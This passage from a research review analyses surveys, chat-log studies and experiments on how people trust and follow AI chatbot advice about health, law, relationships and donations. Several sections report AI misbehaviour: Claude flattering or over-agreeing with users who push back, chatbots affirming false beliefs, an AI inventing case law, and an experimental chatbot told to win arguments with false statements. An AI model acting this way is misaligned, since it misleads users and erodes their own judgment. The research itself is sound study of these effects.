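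Personal finance therefore accounts for well under 1 percent of all conversations in the sample. But many career questions are also partly about money, and leaving a job on a chatbot's advice could cost more than choosing the wrong savings account. Anthropic's 2.9 percent in 2025 covered only emotional and personal exchanges, so the 6 percent doesn't mean that guidance has doubled since then.

### Law

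The lowest of the four survey figures is for legal guidance, which 12.7 percent of ChatGPT users had sought, and the order appears to be the same in conversation logs. Legal questions were one of nine subjects in Anthropic's study of guidance but were outside the top four, so they made up less than 11 percent of guidance conversations.

The share of all users who ask AI about law is low, but it is a poor measure of how much people depend on AI for legal help. Most people could use a doctor's advice every year but may go a decade without needing a lawyer. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer might be very likely to ask a chatbot, but she would barely affect the results of a survey of all users. A better measure would be the share of people with a legal problem and no lawyer who consult AI, and neither figure measures that. Anthropic did find high-stakes legal questions, for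 example about immigration, and some people told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

Law offers a rare public record of people asking AI a question, failing to check the answer, and acting on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a federal judge sanctioned attorneys for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. The mistake was discovered because court filings are public and the opposing side reads them. Because the case involved trained lawyers, it doesn't show how often people who represent themselves do the same, but it does show that professional training doesn't guarantee that someone will check.

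### How researchers classify the logs

The ChatGPT figures come from messages that a language model classified and no researcher read. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 onwards. After a program removed personal details, the model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The team tested this method by comparing the model's labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

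The study has a category for computer programming and one for recipes, but none for law or personal finance. A question about an eviction notice would probably fall under "Specific Info" or "How-To Advice", along with questions about train times and dripping taps. This is one reason why good log figures exist for feelings and health but not for law.

A separate label records what the user wanted. Forty-nine percent of messages were "Asking", 40 percent were "Doing", in which the user wants ChatGPT to produce something such as an email, and 11 percent were "Expressing". "Asking" covers any request for information or advice, so the 49 percent includes factual questions as well as requests for advice. The examples in the model's instructions range from how to choose a health plan to who was president after Lincoln.

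The sample excluded people who had not logged in, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or had given their age as under 18. It also excluded deleted conversations. A person with an embarrassing or frightening question seems more likely than average to opt out, log out or delete the conversation, so sensitive subjects probably make up a somewhat larger share of all conversations than of the sample.

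Even a perfect classifier could not identify what users do outside the conversation. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22 percent of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. The proportion who had such support must be higher, since people who have already talked to a relative, for example, have no particular reason to tell Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked, and suggests interviewing people afterwards.

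### Handing over judgment

Some transcripts do contain signs of deeper deference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a person away from the facts or from her own values. They looked for three things:

- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude confirms a false belief or presents a guess as certain.
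- **Delegated value judgments.** The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether she is a good person.
- **Delegated actions.** The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to say to a partner.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For delegated actions, mild means the user seeks input but still makes the decision, moderate means she regularly hands over significant decisions, and severe means she does so across many parts of her life.

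Severe distortion of beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe delegation of value judgments and severe delegation of actions were each less common, but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 cases of severe belief distortion.

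The rates are far higher where people seek consequential advice. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5 percent of those on health and wellness, showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which makes up about 40 percent of Claude's traffic and pulls down the average. The 8 percent includes conversations in which Claude affirmed a user's mistaken belief to please them and the user delegated nothing, so it is not a rate of delegation.

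In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest. Claude gave them exact messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait. The users appeared to send the messages with few changes and come back for the next one. Some people who had sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, about one in 5,600. They regard this as a lower bound, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report a regret. The figure excludes people who followed Claude's advice and were content with the result, so it is not the rate at which people follow that advice. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference is not harmful in itself.

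The ratings are also fairly coarse. The larger model came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all those that humans had not rated severe. The first screening missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The contrast between relationships and software is large enough that such errors would not erase it, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

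Among conversations on which users chose to send feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the rise, which might reflect growing trust in AI or just a change in who sends feedback. Judging by these ratings, people who hand their decisions to Claude, or hear from it that they are right, tend to like the experience at the time.

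### Questioning the answers

Chat logs show some of the checking that users do within a conversation. Biswas and Lin studied users' replies immediately after a chatbot's answer in WildChat and in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public. A language model sorted the replies. Questions like "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" counted as checking, disputing the answer or offering a correction counted as challenging, and simply carrying on counted as accepting.

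Users checked or challenged the AI's answer in 28.7 percent of 368,644 replies to answers that a person could in principle check. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned at least 70 percent of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0 percent) than in writing (5.2 percent). A user can see at once when code fails, but may not notice for days that advice about a rash was bad.

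The other 71.3 percent may include users who checked the answer. A user who looked up the dose of a medicine on a pharmacy's website and found that the chatbot was right would probably carry on with the conversation, and the model would label her reply as accepting. About 32 percent of the answers these users received invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. Anyone who wanted to check the rest had to search for a source themselves, and the log would not show that search.

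The study includes an answer only if the user replied, so it misses people who read one answer and leave. People who publish or donate their conversations may also differ from those who don't. The model's labels are imperfect too. A human reviewer agreed with 89 percent of its checking labels and 92 percent of its challenging labels, but only 81 percent of its accepting labels.

The rate of questioning may be lower than 28.7 percent for personal advice. In Anthropic's guidance study, people pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of conversations about relationships and in an average of 15 percent in other domains. The rate per answer is probably lower still, because a conversation may contain several answers. The comparison with 28.7 percent is loose, since asking for a source may not count as pushing back.

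Questioning a chatbot also doesn't check its advice the way asking someone else does. Anthropic judged that Claude gave excessive agreement or praise in 18 percent of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent of those where the user did not. A user who objects to good advice may therefore talk Claude out of it and think she has checked the advice.

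## Are the people who distrust AI the same people who consult it?

Two totals from one poll show that many Americans who say they distrust AI have also used it. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 76 percent of adults said they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, and all but 27 percent had used AI tools. The two groups, 76 and 73 percent, add up to more than everyone, so some people must belong to both:

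minimum overlap = 76 + 73 − 100 = 49 percent of adults

The true overlap could be as high as 73 percent, if everyone who has used AI also distrusts it.

The minimum overlap depends on counting "only some of the time" as distrust. If only "hardly ever" counts, distrust falls to 27 percent and the minimum overlap falls to zero, because the people who hardly ever trust AI could all be people who have never used it.

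The poll totals reveal little about how many people who consult AI on consequential matters also distrust it. If 76 percent of adults distrust AI, as in Quinnipiac's poll, and 32 percent have used it for health, as in KFF's March poll, then between 8 percent (76 + 32 − 100) and 32 percent of adults do both. Anywhere from a quarter to all of the people who ask AI about their health might therefore distrust it. The two figures also come from different samples, and Quinnipiac's question did not mention health.

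The same limit applies to Raynes and Maese's suggestion that many Americans make health care decisions on AI's information "without full confidence in its accuracy". Among the recent users in their data, 14 percent had skipped a doctor's visit because of AI's advice and only 4 percent strongly trusted its accuracy. At least 10 percent therefore skipped a visit without strong trust, which supports their wording. But 33 percent trusted AI's accuracy at least somewhat, and everyone who skipped a visit could be among them. The totals don't show that anyone skipped a visit on advice they distrusted.

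Comparing age groups can be misleading too, because the young people who use AI may not be the ones who dislike it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 use AI more than older adults and are also the most negative about it, with 48 percent expecting it to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and older. But individuals who are wary of AI tend to use it less. In a June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 60 percent of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21 percent of those who were more concerned.

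### Trust among users and non-users

KFF asked the same people about trust and use, so its poll can show how far the two groups overlap. Of those who had used AI for physical health in the past year, 69 percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. Of those who had not, 18 percent did. Since 29 percent of adults had used it for physical health, one can work out the share of all adults in each position:

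| Share of all adults | Trust AI on health | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked AI about physical health | 20% | 9% | 29% |
| Did not ask | 13% | 58% | 71% |
| Total | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The bottom row is consistent with the figure Health Populi (2026) quotes from the same poll, that one-third of adults trust AI on physical health.

The largest group, 58 percent of adults, neither trusts AI on health nor asks it, so their behavior matches their stated views. Only 9 percent asked without trusting it, compared with the 19 percent or so (0.29 × 0.67) expected if trust and use were unrelated. Among people who trust AI on health, 61 percent had asked it, compared with 13 percent of those who don't. For mental health, 62 percent of users and 16 percent of non-users trusted AI, and about 6 percent of adults asked without trusting it.

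People who avoid chatbots often give distrust as a reason. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51 percent of adults who don't use chatbots why not, and 45 percent said a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information. Another 30 percent called this a minor reason. Together, these two groups make up nearly 40 percent of all adults.

Another survey, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar estimate of how many people consult AI without trusting it. Among people who get health information from chatbots, 18 percent rated it very or extremely accurate, 58 percent somewhat accurate, and 23 percent not too accurate or not at all accurate. About 40 percent of adults get health information from chatbots at least rarely, so the doubtful 23 percent amount to about 9 percent of adults,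 the same share as in KFF's poll. The exact match is partly luck, because the two polls defined both use and doubt differently.

The same survey suggests that people who doubt chatbots mostly consult them less often. Among people who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45 percent rated it highly accurate, compared with 13 percent of those who do so sometimes or rarely.

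Among the recent AI users in Gallup's survey, Raynes and Maese report that 33 percent trusted AI's health information, 33 percent neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34 percent distrusted it. KFF's 69 percent is about twice as high, but much of the difference may come from the answer options. Gallup's question, which appears in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, has a neutral option, while KFF reports no neutral group. If everyone in Gallup's neutral third had chosen "a fair amount" instead, trust would have been 66 percent.

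By these three measures, between 23 and 34 percent of people who ask AI about their health doubt what it tells them. Each survey measured trust and use at a single point in time, so the surveys can't show whether people use AI because they trust it or come to trust it by using it.

Poor answers from AI can't explain why most of the doubters distrust it. In KFF's poll, 92 percent of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about their physical health, while 31 percent did not trust AI on health. At least 23 percent of users (92 + 31 − 100) must therefore have been satisfied with the answers without trusting the source.

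### AI in general and one question about a rash

Psychologists have a standard explanation for why people might distrust something and still use it. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed earlier studies and concluded that an attitude predicts a behaviour well only when both concern the same action, object, setting and time, which is known as the correspondence principle. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's attitude to birth control in general had almost no correlation with whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years (0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their attitude to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

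The pollster's question differs from the woman's behaviour in action, target, setting and time. The pollster asked whether she trusted AI, without specifying a setting or time, while she asked the chatbot on her phone about her rash. A question that matched her behaviour would be something like "If you had a rash this evening, would you ask ChatGPT whether it could wait?"

Many respondents seem to have something other than a chatbot in mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI they thought of, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots and science fiction, and 7 percent images and videos. Only 1 percent named anything medical. But people may not be thinking of that first example when they answer a later question. Quinnipiac's wording, "information generated by AI", probably steers most people away from robots. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative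 AI Boom* (2025) recommends a better test, which is to give respondents different definitions of AI and compare their answers.

Pew's June survey offers some evidence that the same people view AI negatively and its answers favorably. Fifty-two percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 21 percent of this group used chatbots for health. These concerned users made up 11 percent of all adults and about 32 percent of people who used chatbots for health. Only 5 percent of all health users said the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful. Even if all of them were in the concerned group, at least five in six concerned health users found the information at least somewhat helpful.

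Lining up the questions by how closely they match the behaviour gives a rough test of the correspondence principle. Everyone in this table uses AI for health, though each survey defines such use in its own way:

| What the question is about | Negative answer | Share of health users |
|---|---|---|
| The growing use of AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | More concerned than excited | About 32% |
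| AI-generated health information (Raynes and Maese) | Distrust its accuracy | 34% |
| AI tools as a source on health (KFF) | Do not trust them | 31% |
| The health information they get from chatbots (Pasquini and colleagues) | Not accurate | 23% |
| The health information they get from chatbots (Pew Research Center) | Not helpful | 5% |

Narrowing the topic from AI to health makes no visible difference to the share of negative answers. That share falls only when people are asked about information they have received themselves. The last figure overstates the drop, because an answer can seem helpful and be wrong. The two questions about accuracy are a fairer comparison. Between them, doubt falls from 34 to 23 percent, and some of that fall comes from their different answer scales. A mismatch between what people are asked about and what they use could therefore explain perhaps a third of the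 doubt among health users. The other two-thirds is doubt about the information they ask for themselves.

The gap in trust between users and non-users was also wider when KFF asked about a more specific use of AI. In its 2024 poll, 36 percent of people who had used AI for any purpose trusted chatbots on health, compared with about 17 percent of people who had never used it (calculated from the poll's totals), a difference of 19 points. In 2026, KFF divided people by whether they had used AI for physical health, and the difference was 51 points. Two more years of experience with chatbots may explain some of the increase, but it is what one would expect if people who trust AI on a subject tend to be those who use it for that subject.

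### The privacy paradox

Privacy researchers have argued for more than 20 years about a similar gap, which they call the privacy paradox. People say they care about their personal data but give it away for very little. In a 2017 paper, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker report that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were more willing to hand over friends' email addresses when offered a free pizza, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

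In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that the surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while the experiments record a decision about a particular risk in a particular setting. Someone can value privacy highly and still judge that sharing one email address is unlikely to do harm. Solove therefore thinks the decision reveals little about how much people value privacy in general and need not conflict with their survey answers. He rejects the conclusion, drawn by some commentators, that the behaviour shows what people really want and that the survey answers carry little weight.

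Solove's reply applies fairly easily to AI. A woman who thinks AI is bad for the country can still ask it about a rash because she judges that this one question carries little risk. But the argument can explain away a conflict between any attitude and any behaviour, because every choice is more specific than a value. It is convincing only if the conflict shrinks when researchers ask about the particular choice.

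People's actions can conflict with their stated concerns even when a poll asks about nearly the same act. KFF asked about the privacy of "personal medical information provided to AI tools", and 65 percent of people who had uploaded medical records said they were concerned. This group makes up about 8 percent of adults. The poll's totals imply that about 79 percent of other adults are concerned, only 14 points more. Trust in AI's health information, by contrast, differs by 51 points between people who ask AI about health and people who don't. The resemblance to the privacy paradox is therefore limited, because trust is much more closely associated with use than concern about privacy is with keeping records private.

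### Whether people hide their use

Evidence about both who distrusts AI and who consults it comes mostly from what people tell researchers, and their answers may not be true. They might hide their use of AI out of embarrassment, or exaggerate their caution because it sounds sensible.

*Underreporting of AI use*, presented by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas in 2026, tested for hidden use by asking 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers'. About 60 percent said they used it, but the students estimated, on average, that about 90 percent of their peers did. Because the students and their peers come from the same population, the two figures should match if everyone is honest and well informed. According to the University of Chicago, undergraduates in the team's second survey mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

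As KQED notes, the 30-point gap could also mean that students overestimate how many of their peers use AI. Students hear about classmates who use ChatGPT but seldom about those who don't. The second survey can't distinguish between the two explanations because it collected students' opinions about the gap, not evidence of what they had done.

A list experiment avoids this problem by letting people admit something without revealing it to the researcher. Everyone reads a list of statements and reports only how many apply to them, but only some people's lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without that statement and 1.34 with it, about 14 percent of people must have counted it as true.

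Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method with 2,500 people who take part in paid online studies. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3 percent said yes. The list experiment, with the other 1,996, gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that participants hid their AI use, but its estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9.7 to 18.7 percent, so it doesn't rule out a good deal of hiding. These participants probably had more reason to hide their use than someone who asks AI about a rash, since they might expect to lose pay for it.

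The same team then compared the survey with actual behaviour. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and study records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4 percent had used it on at least one study. About 63 percent of the survey's respondents also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43 percent of all respondents had used AI on a study (0.63 × 0.684), three times the list experiment's estimate.

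Shame is a poor explanation for such a large difference, because a list experiment hides each person's answer. Forgetting is more likely. The 408 had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and AI had helped with only 1 percent of them. Someone who asked ChatGPT about one question in a study two years ago may not remember it or think of it as using AI to "help complete" the study. People could forget a quick health question just as easily. The two samples also differ, and Sehgal and colleagues could not confirm that the participants put ChatGPT's output into their final answers.

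If people who distrust AI hide or forget some of their use, more people both distrust it and consult it than the polls show. Under-reported use, however common, therefore can't explain the gap. The real gap would be smaller only if people exaggerated their caution, which neither team measured.

### Reasons to ask a source one doubts

People may also consult AI for reasons unrelated to trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) describes students who trusted human experts more but relied on AI more. In interviews lasting 60 to 75 minutes each, eight graduate students in computer science compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a person and one from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. They saw the pairs first without labels, and then with labels that were correct in one round and swapped in another. After each pair, they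 chose the explanation they preferred and rated their confidence, thinking aloud throughout.

The students said AI makes things up and is weak at mathematics, but they used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student who called it "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more knowledgeable than AI, but said they avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance.

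Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. They interviewed eight students from one field, recruited through class forums and referrals. Such a small sample can show that some people rely on AI despite distrusting it, and how they explain this, but not how common they are. The students also reported their heavy reliance themselves, and the team did not observe them studying. KFF found trust nearly four times as common among people who ask AI about their health as among those who don't, which would not happen if trust and reliance were independent in general. The interviews are better evidence about why some people are exceptions to this pattern.

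Embarrassment probably matters outside universities too. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 35 percent of chatbot users have used one for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. They make up 18 percent of all adults and more than half of the people who use chatbots for health. Yet West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that a majority of recent users still prefer a health care provider for sensitive conversations. Both findings can hold because someone may look up an embarrassing symptom in private and then take it to a doctor.

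Convenience seems to matter too, alongside the cost and access problems some users report. Among people who get health information from chatbots, 48 percent told Pew it was highly convenient to get, but only 18 percent called it highly accurate. Convenience can't be the whole reason for choosing a chatbot, though, because users of websites such as WebMD rated them higher for convenience (59 percent) and accuracy (48 percent), and about equally easy to understand. Chatbots did better on only one of the four qualities in the survey, with 23 percent of users finding their information highly personalised, compared with about one in ten for the websites. Unlike a website, a chatbot can reply to the woman's description of her own rash. These ratings come from different groups of users, so the comparison is loose.

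None of these reasons requires much trust. If asking is free and private, someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time, but not reliably, can still benefit from its answer as long as she treats it as a suggestion.

How much these reasons explain depends on the behaviour. At least 49 percent of adults report both low trust in AI and some use of it, and the best explanation is that they were asked about AI in general but use it for particular tasks. Most of them said they trusted AI "some of the time", and many may use it only for tasks where they expect it to do well. For health advice, most of the apparent gap comes from comparing different people, since the majority of those who distrust AI on health do not ask it. About 9 percent of adults doubt AI's health information but ask for it anyway, most likely for reasons other than trust. The evidence for this is indirect, because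 KFF and Pew report reasons for all users together and not separately for those who distrust AI.

Even these people are not contradicting themselves if they check the reply before acting on it. But if the woman with the rash puts off seeing a doctor solely because of the reply, her distrust has not protected her from the harm a wrong answer could cause.

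## Do people follow AI advice once they have it?

Whether AI advice harms someone depends on what they do after reading it, which surveys and chat logs rarely show. Experimenters can give people AI advice and measure its effect. Some ask participants weeks later what they did. Others check whether participants change an answer or divide money differently, or ask how willing they would be to act on advice they have just read. How much people seem to defer to AI depends a good deal on which measure an experiment uses.

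### Personal advice

The trial closest to everyday life comes from the UK AI Security Institute and is reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults in July 2025 and had each talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. Most then discussed a problem of their own in that area, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about hobbies or interests. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

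Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had. In the hobby group, 59.5 percent said so.

The hobby group's rate changes how the first figure should be read. Nobody in that group had brought a problem, but the model gave them advice anyway, and most of them said they acted on it. Suggestions about a hobby may be easy to follow, and someone who likes board games and hears about a new one might have bought it anyway. But the high rate also suggests that many people will say they followed the advice whatever they talked about. The comparison isolates only the effect of discussing a personal problem rather than a hobby, which raised the rate by 16 points. The trial had no group that received the same advice from a friend, and none that received no advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same things anyway.

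A 20-minute conversation also contains many suggestions, and a person who acted on one of them could reasonably say that she had followed the advice. Suppose the chatbot makes five suggestions and she has a 25 percent chance of acting on each, independently of the others. The chance that she acts on at least one is then

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

which happens to be close to the trial's result. Participants whose conversations contained more advice were somewhat more likely to report following it, although Luettgau and colleagues did not control how much advice each person received and warn against reading this as cause and effect. The share of suggestions that people adopted is probably well below three-quarters.

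Nobody checked what participants had done. They may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The instruction to be cautious could instead have made people less willing to admit that they had followed a chatbot.

#### Stakes

Participants were not clearly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher. A language model graded the most important piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Participants followed advice graded high or very high on these measures more than 60 percent of the time. The estimated trend was slightly downward, but its margin of error just included zero. The severity of the problem mattered more. Participants were most likely to follow advice on problems of medium severity and least likely on problems they rated very severe, where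 62 percent still followed it.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to what is at stake. That fairly describes the data, but the trial was not a strong test because participants mostly raised relatively low-stakes issues, and the researchers could not assign anyone a serious problem. It is also not careless to follow high-stakes advice when the advice is good. For example, someone who told a chatbot about a changing mole would be right to follow its advice to see a doctor.

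Most of the advice in the trial was probably safe. A second model screened every reply and had the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. The team later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09 percent of all replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. The trial therefore measures how much people follow AI advice, but not whether they follow it when they shouldn't.

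The study doesn't show that the advice did people much good. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, and the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may have been ready to make a change anyway.

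#### Who follows

Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, while education and gender made no clear difference. Participants who discussed health followed it more often (73 percent) than those who discussed careers (65 percent). The intention people stated right after the conversation strongly predicted what they later reported doing, as expected under the correspondence principle, since both answers concern the same advice. People were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising.

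These are correlations, but the team also varied the chatbot's instructions at random. Asking it to be more careful, or more specific and practical, had no reliable effect on whether people followed its advice. Giving it the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. That gain is small, but the chatbot had little information compared with one that remembers months of conversations.

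The trial shows that most people say they follow a chatbot's advice, but it doesn't show whether people who distrust chatbots do, because none of these predictors measures general trust in AI.

### An adviser that is always wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, so Jones and colleagues told the chatbot which of two possible answers to defend on each question. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth and last, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the main result is the share of participants who switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

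The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 and a total of 671 psychology undergraduates. The fourth used GPT-5 and 386 American adults recruited online, some of whom served as human advisers.

| Experiment and last question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
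| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: participant sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages show how many participants ended up agreeing with the adviser on the last question. In the first two experiments, that was the question they had felt least sure about, so those who switched gave up little more than a guess. The team estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance in the first experiment. The third experiment was a much harder test, because the chatbot had to talk participants out of an answer that was correct and that they held with an average confidence of 95 percent.

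Participants who saw the correct answers learned whether to believe the chatbot. In the third experiment, it persuaded 67 percent of them if it had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Among participants who did not see the answers, it persuaded 38 percent if it had always been right and 48 percent if it had always been wrong. That difference is not statistically significant, so the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on them. In both of these groups, at least 38 percent gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, which is overreliance even by the stricter of the tests that Raees and Papangelis describe.

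Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such feedback quickly. If the woman's rash clears up, she learns that waiting did no harm this time, but not whether the chatbot had good reason to advise it. If she leaves a job on its advice, she will never know how staying would have turned out.

#### Low ratings and high reliance

In a survey at the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong chatbot gave an average rating of 2.5, though 61 percent of them had just followed its advice on the last question. The experiment seems to have reproduced the gap between stated distrust and actual reliance in a laboratory within half an hour.

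The 2.5 rating is a group average and the 61 percent is a share of the group, so the people who followed the chatbot may not be the ones who rated it lowest. But at least 11 percent must have followed it and rated it below the midpoint of 4. With an average of 2.5 on a scale that starts at 1, no more than half can have given a rating of 4 or higher. At least 50 percent therefore rated it below 4, and the minimum overlap with the 61 percent who followed it is 11 percent (61 + 50 − 100).

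Participants rated the chatbot after seeing the answer to the last question, so some of their distrust may have come from following its fifth piece of wrong advice. But it had already been wrong four times before that question. Since each question had only two answers, anyone who had concluded that the chatbot was always wrong could have picked the other answer.

The second experiment partly avoids this timing problem because participants never saw the correct answers. They still estimated that the consistently right chatbot had made fewer mistakes than the consistently wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 7), yet the two persuaded them equally often. Jones and colleagues think people may notice that an adviser is unreliable, but not strongly enough to act differently. If so, survey answers can contain some accurate information about an adviser that people's choices do not reflect,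 and it would be a mistake to dismiss those answers as noise.

#### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the adviser in 83 percent of conversations with the AI and 65 percent of those with a human. These figures cover all five conversations, including many in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the results work out to about 71 percent for the AI and 48 percent for humans, a wider gap.

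This doesn't show that people prefer machines. The researchers called every adviser "an advisor" without saying whether it was a human or an AI. Nearly all participants who had the AI recognised it, but 53 percent of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to whether the adviser persuaded them. The content of the messages probably mattered more. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for humans. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of physics, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they had rejected. A physics teacher might have done much better. The woman with the rash is choosing between a chatbot and a doctor, and we can learn little about that choice from this experiment.

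Participants also relied heavily on the AI from the start and stopped only if they saw it fail. In the first conversation, before it had any record, it persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it. With a perfect record, that share rose only to 90 percent by the last conversation.

Across the first three experiments, participants who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability did not. Of the tactics the team looked for in the transcripts, flattery had the clearest association with success. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people followed flattering chatbots more often. Neither team varied flattery at random, so flattery may be a sign that a conversation is going well rather than the cause.

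The experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot could mislead someone about her own life. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and few people care about the answer to a puzzle about a canoe. They answered again as soon as the conversation ended, so some may have given in briefly and changed their minds later. The chatbot was also instructed to win the argument by any means, including false statements, whereas an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake will often back down when a user objects.

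### Higher ratings and the same donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse of the usual gap, in which people report little trust in AI but rely on it anyway. The team entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, about a third discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, a third with another participant and a third with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as human advisers. Unlike Jones and colleagues, the team told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI.

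Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 counts as large. They also found the AI more rational and its advice more convincing. But those who talked to it gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 among those who talked to a person and £30.40 among those who talked to nobody. None of these differences in giving was statistically significant.

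The paper's full title includes the claim that "neither changes incentivised behaviour", which is a little stronger than the data support. Given the published test results, it is plausible that people with AI advice gave anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more on average than people without advice. The experiment rules out a large increase in generosity but not a moderate decrease.

#### Why the ratings did not matter

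The advice itself explains much of the result. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and humans £35.90. Even if participants had given the AI's suggestion much more weight, such similar suggestions would tend to move them to about the same place. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly what it would do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it adapted to what the participant wanted.

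The AI also endorsed the participant's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and hardly ever challenged them. Someone who plans to give £25, is told that this is a thoughtful choice and then gives £25 has acted in line with the advice without changing her behaviour. Weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the original plan, and an unchanged donation doesn't show whether she trusted the adviser or ignored it.

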